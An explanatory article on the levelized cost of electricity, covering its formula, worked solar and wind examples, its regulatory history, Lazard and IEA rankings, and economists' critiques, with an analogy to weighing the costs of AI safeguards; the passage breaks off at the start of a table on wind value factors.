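# Levelized cost of electricity, its critics, and what they imply for costing AI safeguards

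## What does levelized cost measure, and what would the same thing be for a safeguard?

The levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) is the average cost of producing a unit of electricity over a power plant's whole life. Analysts calculate it by dividing the cost of building, running and dismantling the plant by the electricity it will generate, after adjusting both totals for the passage of time. The result is a price, usually in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy a plant delivers in one hour at a power of one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts). Governments, banks and energy agencies publish these figures for wind farms, solar parks, reactors and gas plants, and many readers treat them as a ranking. Economists object that the ranking misleads because a plant operates as part of a grid, while its LCOE describes the plant alone. Developers of artificial intelligence face a choice that looks rather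 similar, since they protect their systems with several safeguards at once, each of which costs something, and have to decide which are worth paying for.

### The formula

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it in the meantime. Discounting converts future sums to their present value. At a yearly discount rate r, a sum due in t years has a present value equal to that sum divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, so at 7% a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $51 now. Costing power plants requires discounting because their bills come due at such different times. Nearly all of the spending on a solar park comes before it produces any revenue, while a gas plant needs fuel every year. The bill for dismantling a nuclear plant comes due in some sixty years, and at 7% each $100 of it has a present value of less than $2.

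The International Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), in their joint report *Projected Costs of Generating Electricity*, derive levelized cost from a break-even condition. Suppose that a plant sells everything it produces at one constant price P for its whole life. Its investors exactly break even, after earning their required return, when the present value of the revenue equals the present value of the costs:

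Σ P × Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Eₜ is the electricity produced in year t, and Cₜ is everything the plant costs in that year: construction, operation and maintenance, fuel, any charge for carbon emissions, dismantling and waste. The sign Σ adds up all the years from the start of construction to the end of dismantling. Since P never changes, it can come out of the sum, and dividing both sides by what remains gives the formula:

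LCOE = P = [Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Levelized cost is the sum of discounted costs divided by the sum of discounted output. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the discounting of output really applies to the revenue from the electricity. Solving for the price moves it to the other side of the equation and leaves the discount factors on the output, which puzzles many people at first because electricity earns no interest.

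The formula includes costs only up to the point where the plant meets the grid. It excludes transmission lines and whatever other plants must do to keep supply and demand in balance. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), a much-cited annual survey, sets nearly the same boundary and states that its figures do not give the total system cost of an extra MWh or the best mix of plants.

### A solar plant, worked through

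A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at any moment. The formula also uses its capacity factor, which is its actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A plant with a capacity factor of 30% can spend many hours at partial output, rather than running at full power for 30% of the hours and standing idle for the rest. Wind turbines do this, as the economist Paul Joskow (2010) explains in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, because over much of a turbine's range its output rises with the cube of the wind speed, so twice the wind speed gives eight times the power.

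Suppose one kilowatt of solar capacity costs $1,000 to build and $15 a year to maintain, lasts 25 years, burns no fuel, and has a capacity factor of 25%. (The $1,000 is a convenient round figure. Lazard puts large American solar plants at $1,250 to $1,850 per kW.) A year has 8,760 hours, so this kilowatt generates 0.25 × 8,760 = 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year, or 2.19 MWh.

Because upkeep and output are the same every year, there is a short cut that avoids writing out 25 terms. The capital recovery factor converts a sum spent today into equal yearly payments with the same present value, much as a bank converts a house price into mortgage payments. NLR, the American energy laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives it as follows, with n for the number of years:

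Capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1]

At a 7% discount rate over 25 years, the factor is 0.0858, so the $1,000 becomes $85.81 a year. Adding $15 for upkeep brings the yearly cost to $100.81. Dividing that by the yearly output of 2.19 MWh gives a levelized cost of about $46 per MWh. The full formula gives the same result, since it divides discounted costs of $1,175 by discounted output of 25.5 MWh. At 10%, the factor is 0.1102, the yearly cost rises to $125.17, and the levelized cost is about $57 per MWh.

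| Discount rate | Capital recovery factor | Yearly capital charge per kW | Yearly upkeep per kW | LCOE per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0400 | $40.00 | $15 | $25 |
| 3% | 0.0574 | $57.43 | $15 | $33 |
| 7% | 0.0858 | $85.81 | $15 | $46 |
| 10% | 0.1102 | $110.17 | $15 | $57 |

The panels, sunshine and maintenance crew are the same in every row, but the cost at 10% is more than double the cost at 0%. The difference is the return paid to the people who financed the plant. That return accounts for about $21 of the $46 at a 7% rate, and about $32 of the $57 at 10%.

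Analysts therefore have to decide whose cost of capital the discount rate represents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses 3% for a stable market with very secure investments, 7% for a large utility in a deregulated or restructured market, and 10% for a riskier environment. EIA, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, uses a 7.27% after-tax cost of capital and a 30-year cost recovery period for the US figures in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). It also replaces the capital recovery factor with a "fixed charge factor", which includes taxes as well as the return on capital. EIA's *Levelized Cost of Electricity and Levelized Avoided Cost of Electricity Methodology Supplement* (2013) gives the example of a wind turbine that costs $2,000 per kW, with a fixed charge factor of 9%, annual upkeep of $40 per kW and a capacity factor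 of 30%. The same steps as for the solar plant give a levelized cost of $84 per MWh.

Real estimates also rise with the discount rate, as in the toy example, but some technologies are much more sensitive to it than others. In Lazard's 2026 survey, average large-scale solar costs $53 per MWh at a 4.2% cost of capital and $83 at 10.0%. Between the same rates, nuclear power goes from $130 to $291. A combined-cycle gas plant, which burns gas and then uses the waste heat to drive a second turbine, goes from $74 to $105, a smaller proportional rise because much of its cost is fuel. The rate can also change how technologies rank. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found new nuclear plants cheaper than new coal and gas plants at 3%, but more expensive than both at 7% and 10%. Levelized cost therefore depends on financing terms as well as the technology, and a figure quoted without its discount rate is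 hard to use.

The capacity factor deserves the same suspicion. If the solar plant stood on a cloudier site and managed 20% instead of 25%, its cost at a 7% rate would rise from $46 to about $58, slightly more than the increase from moving to a 10% rate. Joskow complains that proponents of both conventional and renewable technologies have tended to assume high capacity factors to advertise a low cost.

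### Where the method came from

According to Joskow, levelized cost emerged when American generating plants operated under cost-of-service regulation, and this history explains much of what it can do. A utility held a monopoly in its area, and a regulator set its prices to cover its costs and a return on its investment. When the utility needed more capacity, it had to choose between long-lived plants with quite different spending profiles, then defend the choice to the regulator. It wanted a fairly simple rule of thumb that the regulator would accept.

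The procedure followed the regulator's accounting rules, which set a plant's depreciation, the return on the money invested in it and its tax treatment. The utility applied these rules to a proposed plant and added the expected running costs to get the sum it would have to collect from its customers in each future year. It discounted those sums to the present, converted the total into a yearly amount that was constant after adjusting for inflation, and divided that amount by the plant's expected yearly output. The utility was supposed to choose the technology with the lowest result.

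An ordinary firm forecasts the price of what it will sell, estimates the net cash an investment will bring in, discounts that cash, and invests if the total exceeds the outlay. The regulated utilities could not do this. They had no wholesale market whose prices could support investment in a new plant, and the prices their customers paid depended on the costs being assessed, so a test of profitability at those prices would have been circular.

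The cost-based rule still worked because utilities used it to compare similar plants. Coal, gas and nuclear plants are dispatchable, meaning the grid's operator can turn them up or down on demand. The usual candidates were also all "base load" plants, which are cheap enough to run that they operate for most of the hours in the year and close for maintenance when demand is low. If two plants run in the same hours, their electricity is worth the same, so the plant with the lower levelized cost is also the more valuable investment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency agrees that in the regulated markets of the past, the lowest levelized cost identified the best base load plant.

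The rule lets cost (Cₜ) and output (Eₜ) vary by year but assumes a constant price, P. The price is the same from year to year and, more importantly, from hour to hour, so a MWh delivered at 3 a.m. on a mild spring night counts as much as one delivered on the hottest evening of the summer. Joskow describes this as treating all electricity as one homogeneous product. The assumption is harmless when comparing two base load plants, because any error it introduces is the same for both.

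Wind and solar plants are intermittent, so the operator has to work around whatever the wind and sun provide. They may not produce in the same hours as a nuclear plant or as each other, and Joskow constructs numerical examples in which plants with almost equal levelized costs earn very different amounts. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) therefore separates dispatchable technologies from "resource-constrained" ones, on the grounds that the two groups provide different services to the grid. Levelized cost is still used despite these problems. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes the metric's limits at some length but defends it as uniquely straightforward and transparent, which is a merit in a number that many people with opposing interests have to check.

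### Safeguards for AI systems

A safeguard here is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards change the model itself. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model during development to decline certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Input classifiers screen requests before the model answers them, and output classifiers screen the answers before the user receives them. A monitor watches what a system does during longer tasks, particularly when it can operate other software, and raises an alarm or halts the work. In human review, a person checks doubtful cases. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, so developers commonly use several together, a policy called defence in depth, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

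A standalone cost figure gives the cost of one safeguard without regard to the others in use. The figures that developers have published mostly cover what a safeguard adds to the cost of running a model, but a true counterpart of levelized cost would be a fraction. The numerator would include the expense of building and operating the safeguard, along with less obvious drawbacks such as slower answers and the refusal of harmless requests. Discounting would probably matter little, since much of this spending recurs daily and few classifiers will last for 25 years. The denominator, the harm prevented, is harder to measure. A power plant's output can be metered in MWh, a unit that is the same for every plant, but nobody can meter harm that did not occur. A developer can count the harmful requests that a classifier blocked, but the count gives equal weight to a request that the next safeguard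 would have stopped anyway and one that nothing else would have caught.

A cost per item can help in choosing among items that work as a system if the rest of the system, however complicated, affects each candidate alike. This was clearly true for the regulated utilities, because their candidate plants delivered the same product in the same hours. It may also be true for a developer choosing between two input classifiers that catch and miss much the same requests, but it probably isn't for one choosing between a classifier and a team of human reviewers.

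## How did levelized cost come to shape the public case for clean energy?

Solar researchers began using levelized cost about three decades before it made headlines. In the mid-1970s the US government was paying many contractors to assess solar power plants, but their results were hard to compare because they used different costing methods and financial assumptions. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, introduced a common method for utility-owned solar plants. It calculated a levelized cost from the utility's tax rate and cost of capital and the plant's expenses and yearly output. It required no information about when the utility's customers used electricity or which other plants the utility had.

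*Economic Assessments of Intermittent, Grid-Connected Solar Electric Technologies* (Flaim, Considine and colleagues, 1981) reviewed assessment methods for the Department of Energy and found levelized cost among the most widely used. It was simple to calculate, and researchers, planners and potential customers all understood the result. The department also wanted cost goals for its research programme, the costs at which solar plants would compete with conventional ones, and a single price was an easy goal to state. But the review judged levelized cost inadequate for comparing intermittent plants with conventional ones, because it gives every kilowatt-hour the same value. *A uniform economic valuation methodology for solar photovoltaic applications* (Carpenter and Tabors, 1978) had already proposed measuring what a solar system is worth to its user instead. The most accurate way to estimate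 that worth was to model the whole utility, which Flaim and colleagues admitted was too expensive for many purposes, and this was partly why analysts kept using levelized cost despite its known flaw.

### Grid parity

By the mid-2000s, the old cost goal was popularly known as grid parity. A plant reaches grid parity when its levelized cost falls to the price of electricity from the grid, and many people expected wind and solar to spread without subsidy once they reached it. Commentators announced parity for wind in parts of Europe in the mid-2000s, and for solar in Germany and Australia around 2011.

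Grid parity is difficult to define because the grid has many prices. A household with rooftop panels avoids paying the retail price, which includes the cost of the wires, while a solar park sells at the much lower wholesale price. NEDO, Japan's agency for energy technology, therefore defined three stages of parity, first for homes, then for businesses and then for general power generation. Wholesale prices also vary with the hours in which a plant runs. ERCOT (2010), the Texas grid operator, set a levelized-cost ranking beside market prices in Houston, where the 2009 price was $79 per MWh for a plant with a 15% capacity factor and $34 for one with 90%, presumably because a plant that runs less can be run in the more expensive hours.

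A careless calculation could also make solar seem closer to grid parity than it was. Suppose a one-kilowatt rooftop system costs $5,000 and produces 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years. Dividing the price by the total output gives about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is below a retail price of 20 cents. But this leaves out the return on the money invested. The levelized cost is 24 cents at a discount rate of 3% and 36 cents at 7%, both above the retail price.

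### Lazard's yearly ranking

The investment bank Lazard (2026) says it began its analysis in 2007, when the industry had no standard approach. The early editions made modest claims for renewables. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy Analysis* (2009) compared solar with the cost of peak power in large American cities, which is much easier to beat than the average price. In 2014 Lazard called some alternative technologies competitive "under some scenarios", and warned that this comparison left out the cost of transmission and back-up plants.

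Costs then fell far enough to make such caution look fussy. The table gives Lazard's average costs for new, unsubsidized American plants, in dollars per MWh. Each average is the midpoint between Lazard's low and high estimates.

| Year | Large-scale solar | Onshore wind | Combined-cycle gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $359 | $135 | $83 |
| 2011 | $157 | $71 | $83 |
| 2013 | $98 | $70 | $74 |
| 2015 | $64 | $55 | $65 |
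| 2018 | $43 | $42 | $58 |
| 2021 | $36 | $38 | $60 |
| 2023 | $60 | $50 | $70 |
| 2025 | $58 | $61 | $78 |
| 2026 | $69 | $68 | $90 |

Wind's levelized cost first fell below that of gas in 2011, and solar's did in 2015. Readers can follow this comparison without knowing about power systems. It gives every plant's cost in the same unit and ranks the cheapest first, and a new edition each year shows which technologies are becoming more competitive. Grid parity had been a vague goal, but these figures let anyone see solar become cheaper than gas and then keep getting cheaper.

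The improvement was also real, because solar plants became far cheaper to build. The wholesale price of solar modules fell by about 70% between late 2009 and mid-2011, partly because of a glut. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, found that the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85% in the decade to 2020, as the World Economic Forum (2021) reported. Lazard's American average also fell by 85%, from $248 in 2010 to $37 in 2020. The two organisations used different data, so the fall is unlikely to be an artefact of either one's calculations.

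Since 2021 the American figures have risen. Lazard attributes the rise to higher capital costs, persistently high interest rates, tariffs and repricing by suppliers. To keep years comparable, its main series holds debt at 8% and equity at 12%, so expensive borrowing probably affects the figures mostly through what manufacturers and builders charge. The increase has been very uneven. Lazard's range for solar was $30 to $41 in 2021 and $40 to $98 in 2026. Lazard suspects that some developers have handled the cost pressure much better than others.

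Gas plants have become more expensive too. Utility Dive (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that gas turbines will cost $600 per kW by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 price. Between 2021 and 2026, the levelized cost of solar rose by $33 per MWh, while wind and gas each rose by $30. Renewables lost much of their percentage cost advantage over gas, but the gap in dollars hardly changed, and Lazard still ranks renewables as the cheapest new plants.

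That ranking holds for onshore wind and large solar parks, but offshore wind averages $136, well above gas. The ranges also overlap. A new combined-cycle gas plant costs between $51 and $129, so a good gas project can easily be cheaper than a poor solar one. The one-dollar difference between wind and solar means very little. Lazard omits land, transmission and permitting because they vary so much by site, and in pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, says Lazard* (2026), its managing director Samuel Scroggins said that wind could cost more than solar in practice because it needs more land.

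### "The cheapest source of electricity in history"

The best-known claim about the cost of solar comes from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2020*, published on 13 October 2020. The report described solar as "now the cheapest source of electricity in history" for projects with low-cost financing and strong sunshine (Evans 2020, *Solar is now ‘cheapest electricity in history’, confirms IEA*). Such projects could generate electricity at or below $20 per MWh.

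The IEA's solar estimates were 20–50% lower than the year before, and Evans traced the drop to a new assumption about the cost of capital. The agency had previously used 7–8% for every technology. After reviewing the evidence, it set the rate for solar at 2.6–5.0% in Europe and the United States and 4.4–5.5% in China, but 8.8–10.0% in India. In the earlier example of a $1,000 solar plant, cutting the rate from 7% to 3% lowers the levelized cost by 28%.

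The IEA was right to make this correction if developers could borrow at those rates. But they could do so largely because governments had reduced their risk, for example by guaranteeing the price of their electricity. The record was therefore partly a result of public policy, and a country without such policies could not expect the same cost just by buying the same panels.

The claim that solar was the cheapest electricity in history soon circulated without these conditions. Greenpeace posted it on the day of publication and added "So what are we waiting for?", as Common Dreams (2020) reported. The World Economic Forum's *Solar is now ‘cheapest electricity in history’, confirms IEA* (2020) put the claim first in its summary without mentioning financing or site, and the Forum repeated it in the same form nine months later. The IEA's press release, *World Energy Outlook 2020 shows how the response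 to the Covid crisis* (2020), made the more careful claim that solar projects offered "some of the lowest cost electricity ever seen". It also warned that grids would become a weak link without enough investment.

Some coverage of IRENA's annual cost report dropped a qualifier in much the same way. According to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025), solar plants in 2024 were on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, and onshore wind was 53% cheaper. These figures compare the levelized costs of new plants only, as Argus Media's *Most new renewable energy cheaper than fossils* (2025) made clear. But BusinessGreen wrote in *'Fossil fuels are running out of road'* that 91% of renewable projects worldwide were cheaper than fossil alternatives. Without the word "new", the claim seems to cover existing gas and coal plants, whose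 construction costs have often been paid off.

The latest IRENA report, from July 2026, puts solar at $44 per MWh and onshore wind at $33, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). Solar was unchanged from the year before, while Lazard's solar figure rose by 18% to $69. The two are compatible because IRENA publishes a weighted global average and Lazard takes the midpoint of an American range, but a campaigner citing "the cost of solar" that month could choose either. Even in IRENA's report, Dardour and Zamora (2026) forecast that costs will fall less steeply up to 2035 than in earlier years.

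### The tax-credit fight

Lazard's 2025 edition came out in June, while President Trump and Republicans in Congress were trying to abolish the federal tax credits for wind and solar. Scientific American's *Wind and Solar Energy Are Cheaper Than Electricity from Fossil-Fuel Plants* led with the finding that new renewable plants could compete without subsidies. This was an awkward defence of the credits, because opponents can reasonably ask why taxpayers should keep supporting a technology that is already the cheapest.

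*The myth of 'cheap' wind and solar*, published by American Experiment, a conservative think tank in Minnesota, argues that developers of cheap power should not have to abandon projects when a tax credit expires. It also objects that Lazard compares new plants only with other new plants, omits the cost of keeping the whole system reliable, and writes for financiers rather than grid planners. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, had criticised levelized cost on similar grounds, so the complaint about system costs did not come only from opponents of renewables.

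Lazard's own figures support the point about existing plants. Its 2026 edition puts the cost of running an existing combined-cycle gas plant at $32 to $51 per MWh, less than the cost of most new solar. But this advantage only matters while existing plants can meet demand. Harrison Fell, who studies electricity markets at North Carolina State University, told Scientific American that existing plants could cover short-term growth in demand, but that wind and solar with storage looked competitive with gas if the country needed a lot more power.

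The argument about subsidies is weaker than it sounds. Costs vary greatly between projects, so an average below that of gas does not mean that every solar park can cover its costs. Lazard estimates that the production tax credit, which pays a plant for each MWh it generates, lowers the cost of the cheapest solar from $40 to $16 per MWh. Only some projects would go ahead without that money. The argument does refute the slogan that solar is now cheapest everywhere, and supporters who used that slogan left themselves open to the reply.

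Critics of Lazard's ranking also responded with a ranking of their own. American Experiment cites estimates for Minnesota in which electricity from new wind farms costs $62.91 per MWh, twice as much as from existing coal plants, and electricity from new solar costs 3.3 times as much. Despite Lazard's ranking, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025, which brought forward the deadlines for the wind and solar credits but kept the credit for storage through 2033.

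### Did the number change decisions?

Examples of people quoting levelized cost are much easier to find than decisions it changed. Scientific American says Lazard's report helps guide investment decisions, and American Experiment complains that activists and even regulators cite its charts, but neither identifies a plant that anyone built or cancelled because of the report.

There is better evidence that cost estimates changed forecasts. The IEA's main scenario in 2020 projected 43% more solar output in 2040 than its 2018 edition did, and Evans attributes this partly to the lower cost estimates and partly to new government policies. Governments and companies consult these scenarios when they plan, so a revised cost of capital could have affected their choices even if they never looked at a levelized cost, though it is hard to say how much.

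Auctions come closer to showing a direct effect. In a typical auction for renewable power, developers bid the price per MWh at which they would build, and the government gives contracts to the lowest bidders. Engineering News (2020) reports that the lowest solar price announced by October 2020 was $13 per MWh, from an auction in Portugal that August. Such a bid resembles the constant price in the levelized-cost formula, and a government that takes the lowest bid is ranking plants by cost per MWh. If all the bidders offer solar, the comparison is sounder than Lazard's, because their plants will produce in much the same hours. But bidders work out their own costs and required returns, and don't need to consult a published average. Auctions are therefore good evidence that ranking by price per MWh decides who builds, but weak evidence for the influence of Lazard or the IEA.

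Recent American investment does not follow the levelized cost ranking closely. Companies have announced many more gas plants even though new combined-cycle gas is more expensive than in any earlier year of Lazard's series. Lazard attributes the announcements to rising forecasts of electricity demand. It still expects wind, solar and storage to provide most of the capacity the country adds in the near term, because developers can finish them quickly.

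## Why do economists say that levelized cost misleads?

Levelized cost is what a plant must earn per MWh to pay for itself. Whether it will earn that much depends on the price of electricity in the hours when it runs. Joskow argues that these prices differ too much between plants for a ranking by levelized cost alone to be useful. The highest hourly price in a year can be as much as 10,000 times the lowest, if one includes payments to plants for being available at critical times.

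Electricity prices vary more than those of most commodities. Demand rises and falls through the day, supply has to match it at every moment, and storage is expensive, so traders cannot buy cheap power at 3 a.m. and sell it all at dinner time. Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer (2015), in *Why wind is not coal*, compare German electricity prices in 2012 with the prices of other fuels. The gap between the year's highest and lowest prices was about ten times the average price for electricity, but only 70% of the average for natural gas and 36% for crude oil. They conclude that a wind farm and a coal plant deliver the same physical product but sell different economic goods, just as a hotel room during a trade fair is a different good from the same room a week later. Electricity also differs by place, because power lines have limited capacity, and by how quickly a plant can respond when demand is higher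 than expected, but Joskow's example needs only the difference in time.

### Two plants with almost the same levelized cost

In Joskow's example, electricity sells for $90 per MWh during the year's 3,000 peak hours, when demand is high, and for $40 during the other 5,760 hours. An investor can choose between two one-megawatt plants, each too small to affect these prices.

The dispatchable plant resembles a nuclear reactor. It costs $300,000 a year to finance and maintain, plus $20 for every MWh it generates. Since $20 is below the market price in both periods, the plant runs whenever it can. It closes for maintenance for 10% of the year, always off-peak, and so produces 7,884 MWh. The wind plant costs $150,000 a year and nothing extra to run. Its capacity factor is 30%, which gives 2,628 MWh. The levelized costs are:

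Dispatchable: $300,000 ÷ 7,884 + $20 = $58.05 per MWh

Wind: $150,000 ÷ 2,628 = $57.08 per MWh

By this measure, the wind plant is slightly better. The dispatchable plant earns $465,360 a year by selling 3,000 MWh at $90 and 4,884 MWh at $40. Its costs are $457,680, so it makes a profit of $7,680 a year. The wind plant's revenue depends on when the wind blows, so Joskow considers three possibilities.

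| Plant | Peak MWh | Off-peak MWh | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost | Profit | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | 3,000 | 4,884 | $465,360 | $457,680 | $7,680 | $59.03 |
| Wind, all off-peak | 0 | 2,628 | $105,120 | $150,000 | −$44,880 | $40.00 |
| Wind, partly peak | 500 | 2,128 | $130,120 | $150,000 | −$19,880 | $49.51 |
| Wind, all peak | 2,628 | 0 | $236,520 | $150,000 | $86,520 | $90.00 |

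The wind plant has a levelized cost of $57.08 in all three cases, but its financial result ranges from a heavy loss to a profit eleven times that of the dispatchable plant.

Joskow admits that the first case is extreme, but he thinks it is not wildly different from wind power in California. In the second, more ordinary case, the turbine runs at 17% of capacity in peak hours. Wind farms in New York ran at between 14% and 23% on summer afternoons from 2007 to 2009. A wind farm would need remarkable luck to match the third case. Solar power fits it better, although clouds interrupt solar output and prices may peak after the sun has begun to fade.

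The last column of the table is an average of market prices, weighted by how much the plant produces at each price:

Average price earned = Σ pₕ × Eₕ ÷ Σ Eₕ

Here pₕ is the price in hour h and Eₕ is the plant's output in that hour. Profit per MWh is this average minus the levelized cost. Joskow's market price averages $57.12 per MWh over all hours of the year. A wind plant with perfectly steady output would earn exactly that average and make $120 a year, which is almost breaking even. The losses and the profit in the table therefore come almost entirely from when the plants generate. Even the dispatchable plant is profitable only because its maintenance is done off-peak, and it would lose $7,320 if that maintenance were spread evenly across the year.

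Joskow overstates some of his results, though his point holds without the overstatement. He writes that the dispatchable plant's electricity is worth over four times as much as the off-peak wind plant's. That is true per megawatt of capacity, but mostly because the dispatchable plant generates three times as many MWh. Per MWh, its electricity is worth 48% more. He also says that storage able to move all the wind output from off-peak to peak hours would quadruple the output's value, but his own figures give a factor of 2.25.

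The argument is separate from the more familiar complaint that sudden swings in wind power's output cause trouble. Joskow cites an estimate of about $5 per MWh for handling those swings but leaves that cost out of his example. The off-peak wind plant falls short by $17 per MWh even without it.

The constant price in the levelized cost formula is in effect a forecast of electricity prices decades ahead, and usually a bad one. Joskow accepts that official price forecasts deserve scepticism, but leaving them out does not make a ranking by levelized cost neutral.

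### Plants that look too expensive

Joskow's main conclusion is that levelized cost makes wind and solar look too good compared with a base load plant. But it can also make solar look worse than wind when solar is more profitable. Suppose a solar plant has a levelized cost of $80 per MWh and produces only in Joskow's peak hours. It makes $10 on every MWh, while the off-peak wind plant, with a levelized cost of $57, loses $17. A ranking by levelized cost would still put the wind plant first. In the 2011 *American Economic Review* version of the paper, Joskow says that levelized cost "likely overvalues" wind compared with solar.

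Solar power's timing advantage depends on location. *In search of a level playing field for electricity costs* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2018) contrasts the southern United States, where air-conditioning makes demand peak in the sunny months, with the European Union, where demand peaks in winter as the sun sets. The advantage also shrinks as more solar plants generate during the same hours.

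The comparison puts plants that run only when demand is very high at a greater disadvantage. Hirth and colleagues give costs for central Europe in 2012. An open-cycle gas turbine, which is cheap to build but burns a lot of fuel, has fixed costs of €60 per kW a year and running costs of €140 per MWh. The figures for a combined-cycle plant are €100 and €55, and for a nuclear plant €400 and €10. If the grid needs a plant for only 300 hours a year, the levelized costs work out at €340 per MWh for the turbine, €388 for the combined-cycle plant and €1,343 for the nuclear plant, so the turbine is the cheapest choice. In a published ranking, however, it would probably look absurd beside a nuclear plant that runs for 95% of the year at €58 per MWh.

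Batteries look bad on levelized cost for the same reason. EIA estimates that American solar plants entering service in 2031 will have a levelized cost of $58.33 per MWh, or $94.20 with a four-hour battery attached. The battery allows the plant to sell electricity after dark, but levelized cost reflects only the added expense of about $36 per MWh.

Buyers who follow such rankings can change what developers build. Joskow points out that if a utility's auction takes the lowest price per MWh, developers have no reason to add storage or to look for sites where the wind blows at useful times. He proposes that developers sell their electricity at market prices and bid the subsidy they would need on top. In his example, the wind plant that runs entirely off-peak would need $17.08 per MWh, and the one with some peak output would need $7.57. The second would win, although both have the same levelized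 cost. Under his proposal, the government also wouldn't have to forecast electricity prices, because each developer would do that when deciding what to bid.

### The EIA's projections for 2031

In its April 2026 report on levelized costs, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) calls direct comparisons across technologies "misleading" as a way to judge which plants are economically competitive. It illustrates this with solar and onshore wind. For plants entering service in 2031, it puts the average levelized cost of solar at $58.33 per MWh and that of onshore wind at $56.75, a difference of less than 3%. Yet it projects negligible additions of solar capacity that year and higher additions of wind, a gap that cost per MWh alone would not lead one to expect.

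These projections come from a model that selects new plants for each of 25 regions based on both what a plant would earn and what it would cost. EIA also publishes a ratio of the two. EIA infers that wind adds more value than solar in certain regions. The accompanying report, *AEO Narrative* (2026), gives part of the reason, which is that solar plants tend to lower midday prices and so reduce the revenue available to new solar plants.

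This evidence is weaker than it may seem. It comes from a model's projections, and EIA claims only that the result "suggests" a difference in value. The two costs are national averages, while the model adds plants in the regions where they are most economical. Some of the new wind may therefore be in places where wind is unusually cheap, which could explain it without any difference in timing. EIA also expects solar to keep growing. In the same scenario, solar and wind each supply about 20% of American electricity in 2050. The projected new wind capacity by 2050 also depends on the price of gas, and is more than five times as large if gas is scarce as if it is plentiful.

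EIA's figures for gas plants illustrate the problem more clearly, because they concern one technology. A new combined-cycle plant has a levelized cost of $77.46 per MWh if a 2024 federal rule remains in force, and $55.51 if it does not. The rule limits such plants to 40% of their possible output unless they capture their carbon emissions. Fuel costs per MWh are much the same in both cases. The rule does not make gas turbines harder to build, but under it the plant has to spread its construction cost over fewer MWh. Someone who saw only the two costs beside wind's $56.75 might conclude that wind was the better choice with the rule and a slightly worse one without it.

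### Comparing like with like

Levelized cost still works for comparing plants that produce at the same times. Suppose a developer is choosing between two solar designs for one site, with levelized costs of $46 and $42 per MWh, and both would generate in the same proportions through the day and the year. Both would earn the same average price, so the second would make $4 more per MWh whatever that price was. The developer can know this without forecasting prices. Toulouse School of Economics, which is otherwise highly critical of levelized cost, recommends it for comparing different types of solar panel.

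The same reasoning can cover two different technologies, as it did for the regulated utilities' base load plants. Hirth and colleagues accept comparing nuclear power with lignite (brown coal), provided that the plants run in similar hours, are about equally far from their customers and are equally slow to adjust their output. But even this comparison can leave out an important difference, because levelized cost does not measure how uncertain fuel costs are. World Resources Institute's *Not All Electricity Is Equal* notes that this uncertainty varies by fuel.

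Two plants that use the same technology can still generate power at different times. Joskow observes that wind farms in different places can have very different patterns of output, so two real sites with identical turbines could differ as the first and third wind plants in his example do. A solar panel facing west generates later in the day than one facing south. The defence of levelized cost is sound, but it does not apply to every comparison between two solar plants or two wind plants, and it does not apply to Lazard's yearly ranking.

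Levelized cost is also suited to tracking the cost of one technology over time. Moraski, Qvist and Spokas (2025) endorse this use in *Beyond LCOE*, a report for the Clean Air Task Force, but reject the metric as a sole guide to long-term planning. Joskow's criticism therefore doesn't apply to the 85% fall in the cost of solar in the decade to 2020, as long as that figure is read as a statement about cost.

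Moraski and colleagues even allow that levelized cost might help in choosing between different technologies on a grid with plenty of plants that can run on demand, little wind or solar power, and no serious congestion on its lines. They argue that some American and European grids fit this description in the 2000s and 2010s, when demand was barely growing, and that this helped make levelized cost a habit. On such a grid, a planner has less need to ask whether a new plant will be available on a winter evening, because existing plants already are. However, World Resources Institute warns that the value of adding one more unit of the same technology may change over time, especially for wind and solar, so a new solar park can cost less than an earlier one and still be a worse investment.

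## Why does a plant's worth depend on what else is on the grid?

In Joskow's example, each plant was too small to change the price of electricity. That is also true of a single wind farm, but a country's wind farms together are large enough to change it. They depend on much the same weather, so they tend to produce a lot at the same time, which lowers the price each of them earns.

### How wind farms lower their own price

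A wholesale electricity market generally uses the plants with the lowest running costs first, then adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The plant in use that is most expensive to run sets the price that all of them receive. A wind farm burns no fuel, so it is used first, and in windy hours it replaces some of the plants with the highest running costs.

Suppose a grid has a constant demand of 60 gigawatts (GW, each of 1,000 MW). It has 10 GW of nuclear plants that cost €10 per MWh to run, 20 GW of lignite at €30, 20 GW of hard coal at €40 and 20 GW of combined-cycle gas at €55. These running costs are the figures Hirth and colleagues give for central Europe. The wind blows for half the hours of the year and stops for the rest. In calm hours gas plants set the price, at €55. In windy hours the price depends on how many wind farms there are. The last column of the table gives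 wind's value factor, which is the average price wind earns divided by the average market price over the year.

| Wind output in windy hours | Wind's share of electricity | Plant that sets the price | Price in windy hours | Average price over the year | Wind's value factor |
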